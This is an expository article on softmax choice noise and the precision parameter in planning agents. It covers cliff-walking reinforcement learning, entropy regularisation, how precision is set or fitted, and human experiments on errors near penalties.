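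Unlike the hiker, this agent has no map. It learns the value of each action in each square by trial and error, and the experiment compares two ways of learning. As IntroRL's *Chapter 6 TD Learning* shows in code, they differ only in how they update the estimated value Q of an action after each move. In both, r is the reward just received, and the agent moves Q(s, a) a little way towards a target:

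Q-learning target: r + max Q(s′, b)

SARSA target: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the best action b in the next square, while SARSA (short for "state, action, reward, state, action") uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. Evans and colleagues point out that a Q-learner's estimates don't account for its occasional random exploration, but SARSA's do. Q-learning thus corresponds to the overconfident planner and SARSA to the self-aware one.

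Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and SARSA learns a route further away. Zhong repeated the comparison in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and found the same difference. SARSA's route took more steps but was less risky.

SARSA keeps away from the cliff because random moves make the edge risky. With four possible moves, an epsilon-greedy agent steps into the cliff with probability 0.025 on each square beside it. Over ten such squares, the chance of a fall is about 22%, which lowers the agent's average score by about 22 points. Taking the top row instead adds only four moves. The edge becomes the better route again if the random moves are switched off after training.

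The noise in the cliff-walking experiment is a lapse, so the chance of stepping off stays at 0.025 however bad the fall. For a softmax agent with precision α = 1 and a gap of 100, the chance is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A softmax planner that accounts for its own noise would therefore walk along the edge, as Q-learning does. To fall as often as the epsilon-greedy agent, it would need a precision of about 0.03. At that precision, a step back, which wastes 2 points, would be about 94% as likely as a step forward, and the agent would hardly make progress. Cliff walking is good evidence that an agent should plan for its own errors when they ignore cost. Although the experiment is sometimes taken as a general lesson about noisy agents, it gives no reason to expect a softmax agent to keep away from a severe hazard.

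### Planning that rewards randomness

Entropy regularisation can make a softmax agent keep its distance even from a severe hazard. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied this on a modified cliff grid in *Viability of Future Actions*. The cliff is three squares in the middle of the bottom row, the target is the right-hand column, and each move carries a penalty of 1. They report results by temperature, which is 1/α.

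In one version, a fence keeps the agent out of the cliff. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves away from the fence and takes longer to reach the target. The agent has no danger to avoid, so the cause must be the entropy bonus. A square beside the fence has three usable moves, so its entropy is at most ln(3), or 1.10, compared with ln(4), or 1.39, for a square in the open with four. The agent therefore gives up as much as 0.29 times the temperature of this bonus on each turn beside the fence. Squares leading to the fence also lose some value, and the effect spreads outwards through the grid.

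Whether the entropy-regularised planner prefers the edge or the detour depends on the surroundings. At α = 1, the four exposures on the edge, each with a gap of 1.28, give it a total bonus of 0.98. If the detour is a narrow track with only one possible action per square, the planner prefers the edge. If four squares of the detour each offer a second, equally good action, they add a bonus of 2.77, which leaves 2.37 after the penalty for the longer walk, and the planner prefers the detour. Raising the gap to 5 shrinks the edge bonus to 0.03 but changes neither preference. The planner favours places with many acceptable actions, which are often, but not always, far from a hazard.

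Massiani and colleagues then removed the fence and penalised the agent for entering the cliff. A higher temperature still moves the most likely path away from the edge, but it also makes a dangerous action more likely wherever one is available. As the temperature rises, any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. For example, by the slip formula, a gap of 100 gives a slip probability of 0.000045 at a temperature of 10 and 0.12 at a temperature of 50.

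They prove that a large enough penalty can bring the probability of every dangerous action as close to zero as desired. No finite penalty can make it exactly zero, because a softmax agent gives every action some probability. They also prove that, above a certain finite penalty, the most likely action is always safe. An agent that always takes its most likely action, instead of drawing at random, will then never choose to step off.

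They tested such agents on two simulated machines, a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. The pendulum agents were rewarded for leaning towards an angle of 40° and penalised for going beyond 90°. After training the agents without outside disturbances, they made them always take their most likely action, added random disturbances to the controls and ran 100 episodes at each setting. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances. They also kept the pendulum more upright, further from its target, and hopped more slowly. Some of the robots trained at high temperature learned to stand still.

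These tests support the claim that training with entropy produces cautious plans. They don't show that a softmax agent is safer while it still picks actions at random, because the tested agents had stopped doing so. The disturbances came from outside the agent and didn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, so they were more like slippery ground than softmax noise.

### Other reasons to fall off the grid

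Falls on the cliff grid can also come from an agent's attitude to risk. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) trained softmax policies on the standard cliff grid for agents with different risk attitudes. The paper notes that risk-seeking policies may tend to fall off the cliff, citing a lowest total of −123, which fits one fall and 23 ordinary moves. A risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to good outcomes, so it may accept a chance of falling as part of its plan. Such a fall reflects the agent's training objective as well as its choice noise, and a count of falls can't separate the two.

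In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), the agent falls because the ground is slippery. The paper uses a grid of the same size, with a penalty of 50 for a fall and four kinds of weather. In clear weather, the short path beside the cliff is comparatively safe. In the other three conditions, ice makes six squares near the cliff more slippery, and a detour through the upper rows is often better. The agent has to use unreliable weather data to work out which part of the edge is icy. As in the wet version of the Hiking Problem, a good planner changes its route because of transition noise.

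Neither paper isolates softmax noise as a cause of falls. To do that, an experimenter would have to keep the ground and the agent's utilities fixed, vary only α and the gap, and count the falls. The figures above for the edge and the detour are predictions for such an experiment.

### When the values don't settle

The self-aware planner's equation may also have more than one solution if the agent has no deadline, because the agent's values and choices depend on each other.

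*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman, 2017) gives a small example with two states, one in which the agent acts and one in which the process has ended. The agent has two actions, which we can call "grab" and "wait". Grabbing gives a reward of 0.122 and ends the process with probability 0.34. Waiting gives a reward of only 0.033 but ends the process with probability 0.01. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98. An agent that always grabs collects 0.35 on average, and one that always waits collects 1.11.

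A self-aware softmax agent's choice now depends on how it expects to choose later. The more often it expects to wait in the future, the more staying in the process is worth, and the more likely it is to wait now rather than grab. Solving the equation at α = 17 gives two stable answers, and the same agent in the same world could settle on either. In one, the state is worth 0.61 and the agent waits 86% of the time. In the other, the state is worth 0.88 and the agent waits 96% of the time.

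Small changes in α also have large effects here. At α = 16.55 the equation's only solution is a value of 0.55, and at α = 18 it is 0.99. Asadi and Littman trained a SARSA agent with softmax choice at α = 16.55, and its value estimates never settled. The equation helps explain this, because at that α any value between 0.52 and 0.9 satisfies it to within 0.001. Random learning errors can therefore move the estimate across that whole range with almost nothing to correct it.

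The instability arises because the softmax average can change by more than the action values do. If the better of two actions improves slightly, the average rises both because that action is worth more and because the agent takes it more often. When αΔ is 2.4, the average rises by 1.1 times the improvement. A discount of 0.98 per step isn't enough to offset this, so errors can grow from one step to the next. Log-sum-exp never rises by more than the largest improvement in any action, so with discounting the entropy-regularised planner always has exactly one solution. The overconfident planner does too, because the maximum has the same property.

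The hiker has a deadline, so each square has a single value at each time. Its last decision depends on nothing later, and the earlier values can be calculated by working backwards from there. An agent that learns from experience with no fixed end has no last decision to start from, so its probability of a dangerous step may depend on how its learning happened to go, as well as on its utilities and precision.

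## What the noise level stands for and how it is set

The agent that chose between grabbing and waiting had a precision of 17, yet it took the worse action up to 14% of the time. The hiker, with a precision of only 1, almost never steps onto the hill. This is because the first agent had only a fraction of a unit of utility at stake, while the hiker has nearly 20.

### The units of α

The product αΔ has to be a pure number, so α is measured per unit of utility. If utility is in dollars, an α of 1 per dollar is the same as 0.01 per penny. An agent with α = 1 takes the worse of two actions 27% of the time when the utility gap Δ is 1, and about 4 times in 10⁴⁴ when Δ is 100.

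Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing the precision α by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. An observer can therefore infer only the product of α and the reward scale from choices, and Pitis concludes that nobody can call a temperature right or wrong without first fixing that scale. The same redundancy arises when developers train language models on human ratings. They learn a reward scale from the ratings and also choose a penalty for moving away from the original model, but only the ratio of the two matters, so tuning both repeats the same search.

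To make α easier to interpret, we can convert it into the gap between two actions at which the agent picks the worse one 1% of the time, which is 4.6/α. At α = 1 this gap is 4.6 units, nearly half of what the east peak is worth to the hiker. At α = 1000 it is about a twentieth of the penalty for a single move.

### Choosing a value by hand

Evans and colleagues mostly pick α by hand. They give their hiker α = 1000 on dry ground, 100 in the first wet-weather program, and 1 in the program that demonstrates choice noise. The first two values produce practically the same behavior on the dry short route, where stepping back loses 0.2. Even at α = 100, the hiker makes that mistake only about twice in a billion decisions.

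Picking a value of α by hand is harmless if the results barely change when the modeller reruns the program with other values. But the risk of an accident usually changes a lot with α.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work on reward inference also typically used one constant precision for people, whatever the type or quality of their feedback.

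### Working back from an acceptable risk

The designer of an artificial agent can start from the slip probability p that they are willing to accept. Solving the slip formula for α gives

α ≥ ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ Δ

| Acceptable slip probability | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

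These values are for one exposure with one dangerous action. To keep the total risk of four exposures below one in a million at a gap of 5, the agent needs a precision of 3.0 instead of 2.8. The designer should use the agent's own estimate of the smallest gap on the route. The calculation also relies on the softmax tail, and a precision chosen this way does not protect against lapses.

A designer might ask why the agent should have any choice noise, since Pitis proves that an entropy-regularised planner that discounts the future never collects less reward on average when α rises and the temperature falls. The proof compares two planners at different temperatures. Each maximises its reward plus its temperature times its entropy, so neither would score higher on its own objective by copying the other. This can be true of both only if the hotter planner has at least as much entropy and the cooler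 one at least as much reward.

The result assumes that the agent already knows its world. An agent that is still learning needs to try actions whose values it doesn't know, and the pendulum tests described earlier suggest that training with some randomness can produce sturdier plans. Both are reasons to lower α, but only as far as the risk target allows.

A very low α can also leave the planner with no solution. Pitis gives an example with two actions. "Safe" earns 10 and halves the weight of all later rewards, while "risky" loses 25 and doubles that weight. The best plan never takes the risky action and is worth 20. Below α ≈ 0.38, the entropy-regularised planner's equation has no finite solution, because the risky action keeps enough probability for the repeated doubling to grow without limit.

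### Fitting α to observed choices

For a person or an animal, a modeller has to estimate α. The maximum likelihood estimate is the α that makes the observed choices most probable. If someone chooses a hundred times between two actions whose values differ by 1, and picks the worse one 27 times, the estimate is ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, across many different decisions, the best-fitting α makes the model's predicted total utility equal the total utility of the actions the person took. Two people who face the same decisions and lose the same total utility therefore get the same α, even if one makes dozens of trivial mistakes and the other makes a single terrible one.

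When the person makes no mistakes, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is infinite. A Bayesian modeller avoids this by using a prior, which is the probability they assign to each α before seeing the data. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a programming tutorial, fits α to a list of restaurant choices with a uniform prior from 0 to 5.

The upper end of such a prior can determine the estimated risk. Suppose a diner picks the French restaurant, which is better by 2.1, on all 20 visits. The tutorial's prior then gives an average α of 3.3 and a slip probability of about 1 in 6,000 at a gap of 5. If the prior instead runs from 0 to 50, the same 20 visits give an average α of 26 and a slip probability of about 1 in 85,000.

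In one inference program, Evans and colleagues allow α to be 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1000, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The wide range makes sense if the modeller is unsure of the utility scale, but the steps are large. At a utility gap of 5, the slip probability is 0.67% at α = 1 and about 2 in 10²² at α = 10.

In the program's example, someone puts off a task until the last day before a deadline. A model that leaves out procrastination can account for the delay only with an extremely high noise estimate. If the model allows for people who give too much weight to the present, the delay barely changes the noise estimate. A fitted α can therefore reflect both random error and any predictable behaviour that the planning model leaves out.

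### Schedules and entropy targets

In reinforcement learning, α often follows a schedule during training. The agent starts with noisy choices so that it explores, and becomes more precise later, so most of its slips come early. Suppose α rises evenly from 0 to 2 over 1,000 walks, each with one exposure and a gap of 5 that the agent already knows. The formula predicts about 69 falls, with 64 of them in the first 300 walks.

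A designer can instead specify how random the choices should be and let the program adjust α to match. This entropy target can remove the main safeguard of the softmax rule. With two actions, entropy depends only on αΔ, so enforcing the same target at every decision keeps αΔ constant and makes slips, like lapses, equally likely whatever the gap. A target of 0.04 gives a slip probability of 0.67% whether the gap is 5 or 500, because α falls from 1 to 0.01 as the hazard gets worse.

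A program that applies the target to an average over many decisions uses one α for all of them, so the risk at a rare hazard depends mostly on the ordinary decisions. Suppose the target is half the maximum entropy and nearly every decision is between two actions with a gap of 2. The program then sets α ≈ 1.05, and the agent slips 0.53% of the time at a hazard with a gap of 5. If the ordinary gaps are 0.2 instead, α is ten times higher and the agent almost never slips at that hazard.

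### Less noise near the edge

The precision can also vary from state to state. If the agent on the example path has α = 1 in the open but 2 beside the hazard, its chance of a fall drops from 2.7% to 0.02%. A stricter method is masking, which removes the dangerous action from the agent's options before it chooses. The slip probability is then exactly zero, but the designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. The fence on the modified cliff grid worked as a mask, and it also made nearby squares less attractive to the entropy-regularised planner because the planner had fewer moves there.

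*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people with noise that varies by type of decision. Someone crossing a city first chooses between familiar skills, such as walking or taking a taxi, and then carries one out. In one version of the model, both stages follow the softmax rule, but carrying out the skill has higher precision than choosing it. A walker of this kind beside a hill might choose a poor route and then follow it carefully.

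Letting α vary makes the model harder to test. For two actions with a known gap in value, a modeller can match any error rate below one half by choosing α. If the modeller chooses a separate α for every state after seeing the data, the model fits perfectly but makes no predictions. It needs a rule that ties α to something else, such as practice or time pressure.

### A price for information

One explanation of choice noise is that finding the best action takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, describes someone who doesn't know what the options are worth but can study them, such as a firm deciding how long to interview job candidates and what to ask them. Studying the options further is worthwhile only while the improvement in the choice outweighs the effort. The effort is modeled as λ times the expected fall in uncertainty, with uncertainty measured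 by entropy.

A person who makes the best use of information that takes effort to gather chooses probabilistically. If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, the probabilities follow the softmax rule with α = 1/λ. Otherwise, the formula gains weights that favour options that looked good from the start, and these weights matter more as information becomes harder to gather. If the person knows in advance that some options are identical, they ignore the duplicates, so three identical ways down the hill would count as one without anyone having to sort them into nests.

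Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the cost of changing one's behaviour. An agent has default probabilities p₀ and moves to new probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/α) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ p₀(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its defaults, and 1/α converts that distance into units of utility. In the solution, p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) × exp(α × U(a)), which is the softmax rule when the default probabilities are equal. The agent keeps its defaults when α = 0, and it favours worse actions when α is negative.

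The logarithm follows from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down the possibilities: it depends only on the probability of what remains, it adds up over successive steps, and it is higher when the result is less probable. Ortega and Braun motivate this with a gas molecule in a box held at constant temperature, where each halving of the space takes the same amount of work.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes α as the exchange rate between bits of information and units of utility. With natural logarithms, one bit is equivalent to 0.69/α units of utility. An agent with α = 1, equal defaults and a gap of 5 uses 0.94 bits and has a slip probability of 0.67%. Removing that risk would avoid an average loss of 0.033 but require extra information equivalent to 0.040, so the agent accepts the risk. At a gap of 1, the same agent uses only 0.16 bits. The agent can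 thus take more care when more is at stake, even though the exchange rate is constant.

Defaults can matter as much as precision. Suppose a walker with α = 1 goes straight on 99 times out of 100 by default, and reaches a place where going straight on leads over an edge. If the gap between the two options is 5, the formula gives a 40% chance of a fall, compared with 0.67% for equal defaults. If the default probability of going straight on were only 1%, the chance would be 0.007%. Someone who estimates α in unfamiliar places could therefore badly underestimate the danger of a habit.

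The information-cost argument gives no independent reason to trust the softmax tail. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the softmax form depends on measuring the cost of information with Shannon entropy. With other cost measures, and for a given set of prior beliefs, the best use of information can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random errors to utilities, including one with normal errors.

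### A constraint on what the observer knows

Ortega and Braun point out that the same formula also solves an estimation problem. Suppose an observer knows the average utility an agent obtains and wants to assume as little else as possible. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the observer chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that give this average, and these follow the softmax rule. α then takes the value that reproduces the known average, as in a maximum-likelihood fit. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues built maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on this principle, and Cundy and Filan describe it as one of the two main frameworks for reward inference.

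On this reading, α describes the observer's information and implies nothing about the agent's effort or attention. It is a weak basis for estimating the risk of an accident. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 0, −1 and −5 and loses 0.29 per decision on average. It might take the worst action as often as 5.8% of the time, or it might never take it and choose the middle action 29% of the time. The maximum-entropy estimate for the worst action is 0.5%, with α = 1. That estimate depends on the rule for spreading probability, because the average loss is equally compatible with 5.8% and with zero.

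### Axioms for an agent that values choice

Pitis defends the softmax rule as a standard for how an agent should choose. Pitis first separates chance, which the environment imposes, from choice. Under the two axioms for chance, the agent ranks plans without random choices by expected utility, and its ranking stays consistent as a plan unfolds.

Two further axioms cover choice. Under the first, an extended version of Luce's axiom, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their expected utilities, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action. Under the second, better actions are more likely, and improving any action never lowers the value of the state.

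Pitis proves that an agent that discounts the future and has at least three actions satisfies these axioms exactly when it follows the softmax rule for some α above 0 and values states by log-sum-exp. Such an agent is an entropy-regularised planner. The axioms do not determine α, which remains a design choice.

Much of the result depends on the requirement that links probability to lost value, as Pitis acknowledges. The requirement implies that removing an action with probability P lowers the value of the state by −(1/α) × ln(1 − P). At α = 1 and a gap of 5, removing the dangerous step would lower the value by 0.0067, which equals the bonus that the entropy-regularised planner assigned to the hazard earlier. Self-aware planners violate the requirement, because removing one of several equally good actions does not lower the value for them, even though that action's probability depends on how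 many there are.

Pitis justifies the bonus on the grounds that choice is valuable, because an agent with options can adapt when its estimates change. This is reasonable when the options are useful tools, but it is hard to accept beside a cliff, where an agent that knows it sometimes slips would be better off without the option to step off. The axioms assume that choice is valuable, and Pitis concedes that they do not explain why.

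### When deciding is harder in some places than others

The usual objection to a single α is that people are more careful, or more competent, in some situations than in others. The softmax rule already captures part of this, because it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. However, it doesn't account for how difficult it is to work out an action's value.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for blue when finding the route takes a harder search, even though the best route to orange is equally long in both cases. The utilities have not changed, so a softmax agent with accurate values and a fixed α would choose the same way both times.

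The model gives each agent a planning budget, such as the number of moves it can look ahead. The modeller never sees this budget and infers both it and the agent's goals from the agent's behaviour. The method needs a planner that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far. A single run at the largest budget then also produces the answers for smaller budgets, so testing many budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

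Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated maze walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model with a fitted precision, and it recovered the walkers' planning budgets almost perfectly. However, the test favoured their model because they had generated the data with the same kind of planner.

The gains were much smaller with people. In one game, a player describes a colour and another has to pick it out. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the softmax model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, while a rival model that varied how widely players explored possible moves predicted 43.8%. The inferred chess budgets rose with the player's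 rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. These results support using planning budgets to measure how much people think, but show little advantage for the budget model in predicting people's choices.

A limited search budget causes a different kind of accident from softmax noise. An agent that looks two moves ahead may confidently enter a gully that ends in a drop five moves later, and a deeper drop would not make it more careful. Searching even one move ahead is enough to find a drop one step away. However, the simulated maze walkers still used the softmax rule to choose their move after searching, so they could also step off an edge that the search had found.

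## Experiments on how people err near a penalty

A softmax agent rarely makes a mistake that would greatly reduce its reward, and a self-aware planner allows for the mistakes it expects to make. Both claims can be tested on people. In experiments, people keep away from penalties, but often by the wrong distance, and most of their reasoning errors persist even when the reward is a hundred times larger.

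### Pointing beside a penalty

In 2003 Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to touch a green circle on a screen so quickly that they could not fully control where their finger landed. A red circle overlapped the green one. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) reports that both circles had a radius of about 9 mm and that their centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart. A touch in the green circle earned 100 points, and a touch in the red circle lost 100 or 500, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap counted as both, and a touch outside both circles earned nothing.

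Someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one. Aiming further from the red circle avoids it but misses the green more often, so the best aim depends on how widely the person's touches scatter. People moved their aim as the points and distances changed. They won between 92.0% and 106.9% of what a person with the same scatter and the best aim would win on average. Scores above 100% are possible because the best aim maximises only the average.

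Later experiments found similar shifts. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults aimed further from the red circle when the penalty was higher or the circles were closer together. The slope of their actual aim against the best aim was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the experimenters altered how uncertain participants' movements were, and participants aimed away from the penalty whichever side of the target it was on. *Risk optimization during ongoing movement* extended the task to throwing a ball and again found larger shifts for higher penalties.

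Even with the best aim, a typical person facing a penalty of 100 has about a 3.7% chance of landing in the red circle, nearly all of it in the overlap, according to *Dissecting Bayes*. Aiming further away would lose more from missed green touches than it would save in penalties. These hits therefore result from a risk taken deliberately, like the hurried hiker's fall on wet ground.

### Scatter in the hand

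Motor scatter is closer to transition noise than to softmax choice. The person chooses an aim and the hand lands somewhere near it, much as the hiker on wet ground chooses a direction and may slide sideways. For a given aim and speed, the chance of landing in the red depends on the scatter and the distance from the aim point to the red, but not on the size of the penalty.

A calculation in one dimension shows how much this matters. When the circles are one radius apart, a straight line through their centres crosses a safe strip of green 9 mm wide, with red on one side and blank screen on the other. Let w be the width of the strip, m the distance of the aim from the red edge, and σ the standard deviation of the landing points, which follow a normal distribution. Crossing into the red loses D points, and crossing the outer edge loses R. At the best aim, a tiny shift away from the red saves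 as much at one edge as it loses at the other:

D × exp(−m² ÷ 2σ²) = R × exp(−(w − m)² ÷ 2σ²)

Taking logarithms gives

m = w/2 + (σ²/w) × ln(D/R)

With a scatter of 4 mm and R = 100, the best aim is 4.5 mm from the red edge when the penalty is 100 and 7.4 mm when it is 500. The table compares the resulting hits with those of a softmax chooser that picks between red and green. The gap between its two options equals the penalty, and α is set to match the first row.

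| Penalty | Scatter, aim unchanged | Scatter, best aim | Softmax choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 500 | 13% | 3.3% | 0.008% |

A person with motor scatter can hit the red penalty area less often only by aiming elsewhere, and the best aim point shifts only with the logarithm of the penalty. Under the softmax rule, a higher penalty reduces errors directly and by far more. The pointing tasks therefore provide good evidence on whether people plan around their own noise, but little evidence on whether choice errors become exponentially rarer as the penalty grows.

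The comparison with slippery ground is imperfect. People can normally slow down to reduce the scatter, so Zhang and colleagues set a time limit to prevent this. In the throwing experiment, the shift away from the penalty kept growing until the last phases of the movement, so people may still be adjusting for risk after they begin to move.

### Do people know their own scatter?

Zhang and colleagues showed that the high scores in the 2003 task are weak evidence that people know their own variability accurately. They simulated a person who wrongly believes that every touch is equally likely to land anywhere in a fixed circle around the aim. This person's aim was less than 1 mm from the best one on average and earned 97.0% of the maximum. The scores are sometimes taken to show accurate knowledge, as in the review *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*.

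To test people's beliefs more directly, they then trained 18 people to hit targets quickly, showed them pairs of shapes, a circle and a rectangle, and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight people chose as if they were comparing only areas. The other ten took some account of their scatter, but all underestimated how elongated it was, and eight of the ten treated it as round.

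Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, say that researchers still disagree about whether people can plan optimally around their own variability. They had 120 people make quick eye movements to a bar. One half of the bar gave a reward and the other a penalty twice as large, and both increased towards the centre. In a second block of 300 trials, the experimenters added random noise to the feedback, so that participants' eye movements seemed less accurate than they were.

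People became more cautious, moving their average landing point 0.09° further from the centre, but the best landing point had moved by 0.24° to 0.28°, about three times as far. The instructions may explain part of the shortfall. They told people that a different algorithm was now calculating where they had looked, so people could reasonably have blamed the algorithm for the extra errors.

The strip calculation illustrates the effect of such a shortfall near a penalty. If scatter rises from 4 to 5 mm at a penalty of 500, the best aim moves from 7.4 to 9.0 mm, which keeps the rate of hitting the red at 3.6%. Someone who doesn't adjust their aim hits the red 7% of the time, and someone who makes a third of the adjustment hits it 5.7%.

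Only some kinds of feedback helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. People who saw their score after every movement did best. Those who saw summaries of their last 30 scores did worse, although a summary gives more direct information about variability. Even the best group leaned towards risk. With accurate feedback, 47% of their movements landed in the reward zone but closer to the penalty than was optimal, while 23% were too cautious.

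People may also misjudge small probabilities, which matter most for rare accidents. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2008) compares motor tasks with equivalent economic ones, where such misjudgements are common. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people overweight small probabilities in economic gambles but underestimate them when the odds depend on their own movements. The distortion in *Dissecting Bayes* goes the other way and would turn a 3.5% chance of landing in the overlap into a perceived 5.8%. A modeller therefore can't assume that people are systematically too careless or too careful about a small chance of a motor accident.

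### When the reward rises towards the edge

People plan less well when the reward is highest right beside the danger. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) had 15 people press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal. The score rose towards 100 as the press approached that time, but any later press scored zero.

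Practice made people's timing steadier for about four days, but it improved their choice of when to press less. After nine days and 2,250 trials, ten of the 15 people were still aiming too early or too late, given how much their timing varied. Those who started out taking too much risk or being too cautious generally stayed that way. In a version where late presses also earned points, average timing on the first day did not differ significantly from the optimum, so the difficulty came from the one-sided cut-off.

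Two related experiments found a bias towards risk. In *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, people timed their presses well when the score was symmetric but pressed too close to the cut-off when it was asymmetric. In *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, all seven groups initially aimed too close to the penalty, and a group that kept practising alone continued to do so.

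In *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2013) had people move a cursor as near as they could to the edge of a virtual cliff, either by reaching with an arm or by leaning with the whole body. Most went closer than was optimal. According to *Take a stand on your decisions, or take a sit*, they took more risk when leaning while standing than when reaching while seated.

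Ota and colleagues suggest that people may value points unevenly. They modelled this by raising the number of points to a power, which averaged 2.62 on the first day. At that power, 100 points count about six times as much as 50, so a person would risk more to get close to the edge. Another possible explanation is that people misjudge the probabilities. Either way, the person has planned to go too close, and pressing the button more precisely would not correct the plan.

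These cliffs were only on a screen, but *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* added a physical drop. People chose between risky options for reaching and leaning movements, once at ground level and once on a raised platform. The experimenters expected people to be more cautious on the platform, either because they would value the rewards less or because they would give more weight to the chance of a fall. Either would change how a person evaluates the options, but a modeller who kept the old values and refitted only α could mistake it for a change in choice noise.

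### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested whether very large rewards stop people from making well-known reasoning errors. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that had correct answers. At standard stakes, a correct answer could earn 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30. At high stakes, it could earn 13,000, more than the median student's monthly income.

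Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. In one, students had to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. (The answer is 5.) In others, students had to work out the probability of a disease from a test result, or decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. The disease and card questions came in abstract and more intuitive versions.

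| Task | Correct at standard stakes | Change at high stakes, in percentage points | Largest rise compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Probability, abstract | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Probability, intuitive | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | +3 | 14 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, and higher stakes did not detectably reduce that number's influence. The students tried harder at high stakes, spending 39% longer on each question, but an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of correct answers.

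These results seem to conflict badly with the softmax rule. Suppose we treat the intuitive card problem as a choice between a right and a wrong answer whose values differ by the bonus. A student with a fixed α who errs 41% of the time at standard stakes should then err less than once in a million billion tries at stakes a hundred times higher. The observed error rate at the higher stakes was about 38%, and to reproduce it, α per shilling would have to fall by a factor of about 75.

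But the softmax rule uses the values that the person assigns to the actions, so a student who is convinced that the wrong cards are right will pick them even more reliably when the bonus is larger. The students rated their confidence in their answers to the card problems at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. The experiment therefore shows that a large reward does little to help people who don't know which action is bad. It doesn't show that people take actions they know to be bad just as often when the stakes rise. The softmax calculation may apply to a hiker who sees the drop, but not to one who doesn't know about it because they misread the map.

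The results are also evidence against treating choice noise as only a way to save effort. Under the information-cost models described earlier, someone with more at stake should study the options more closely and choose better. The students spent longer on the options but mostly chose no better. Enke and colleagues think that many of them lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that extra time seldom helped them find it.

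Stakes have clearer effects in other experiments. Enke and colleagues cite experiments on strategic games in which higher payments often brought play closer to equilibrium, as expected under the softmax rule. They also cite work by Ariely and colleagues on "choking under pressure", the possibility that large rewards impair performance, in tasks such as throwing darts and memorising sequences. If precision falls as the stakes rise, errors decline more slowly than they would with a fixed α, or don't decline at all, as happens when an entropy target is enforced at every decision.

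### Noisy learning and deliberate exploration

A person who picks a worse action may have valued the options correctly but chosen with some randomness, as the softmax rule assumes. They may also have learned the values imperfectly, or be trying the action to learn more about it.

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* separates random errors in learning from randomness in choice. It fits a model with both to people's decisions, then simulates learners with one of the two removed to estimate how much reward is lost to each. In one of the three conditions, people chose more randomly but learned more precisely than in the other two. A model with only one noise parameter could miss such opposite changes, because they partly cancel out.

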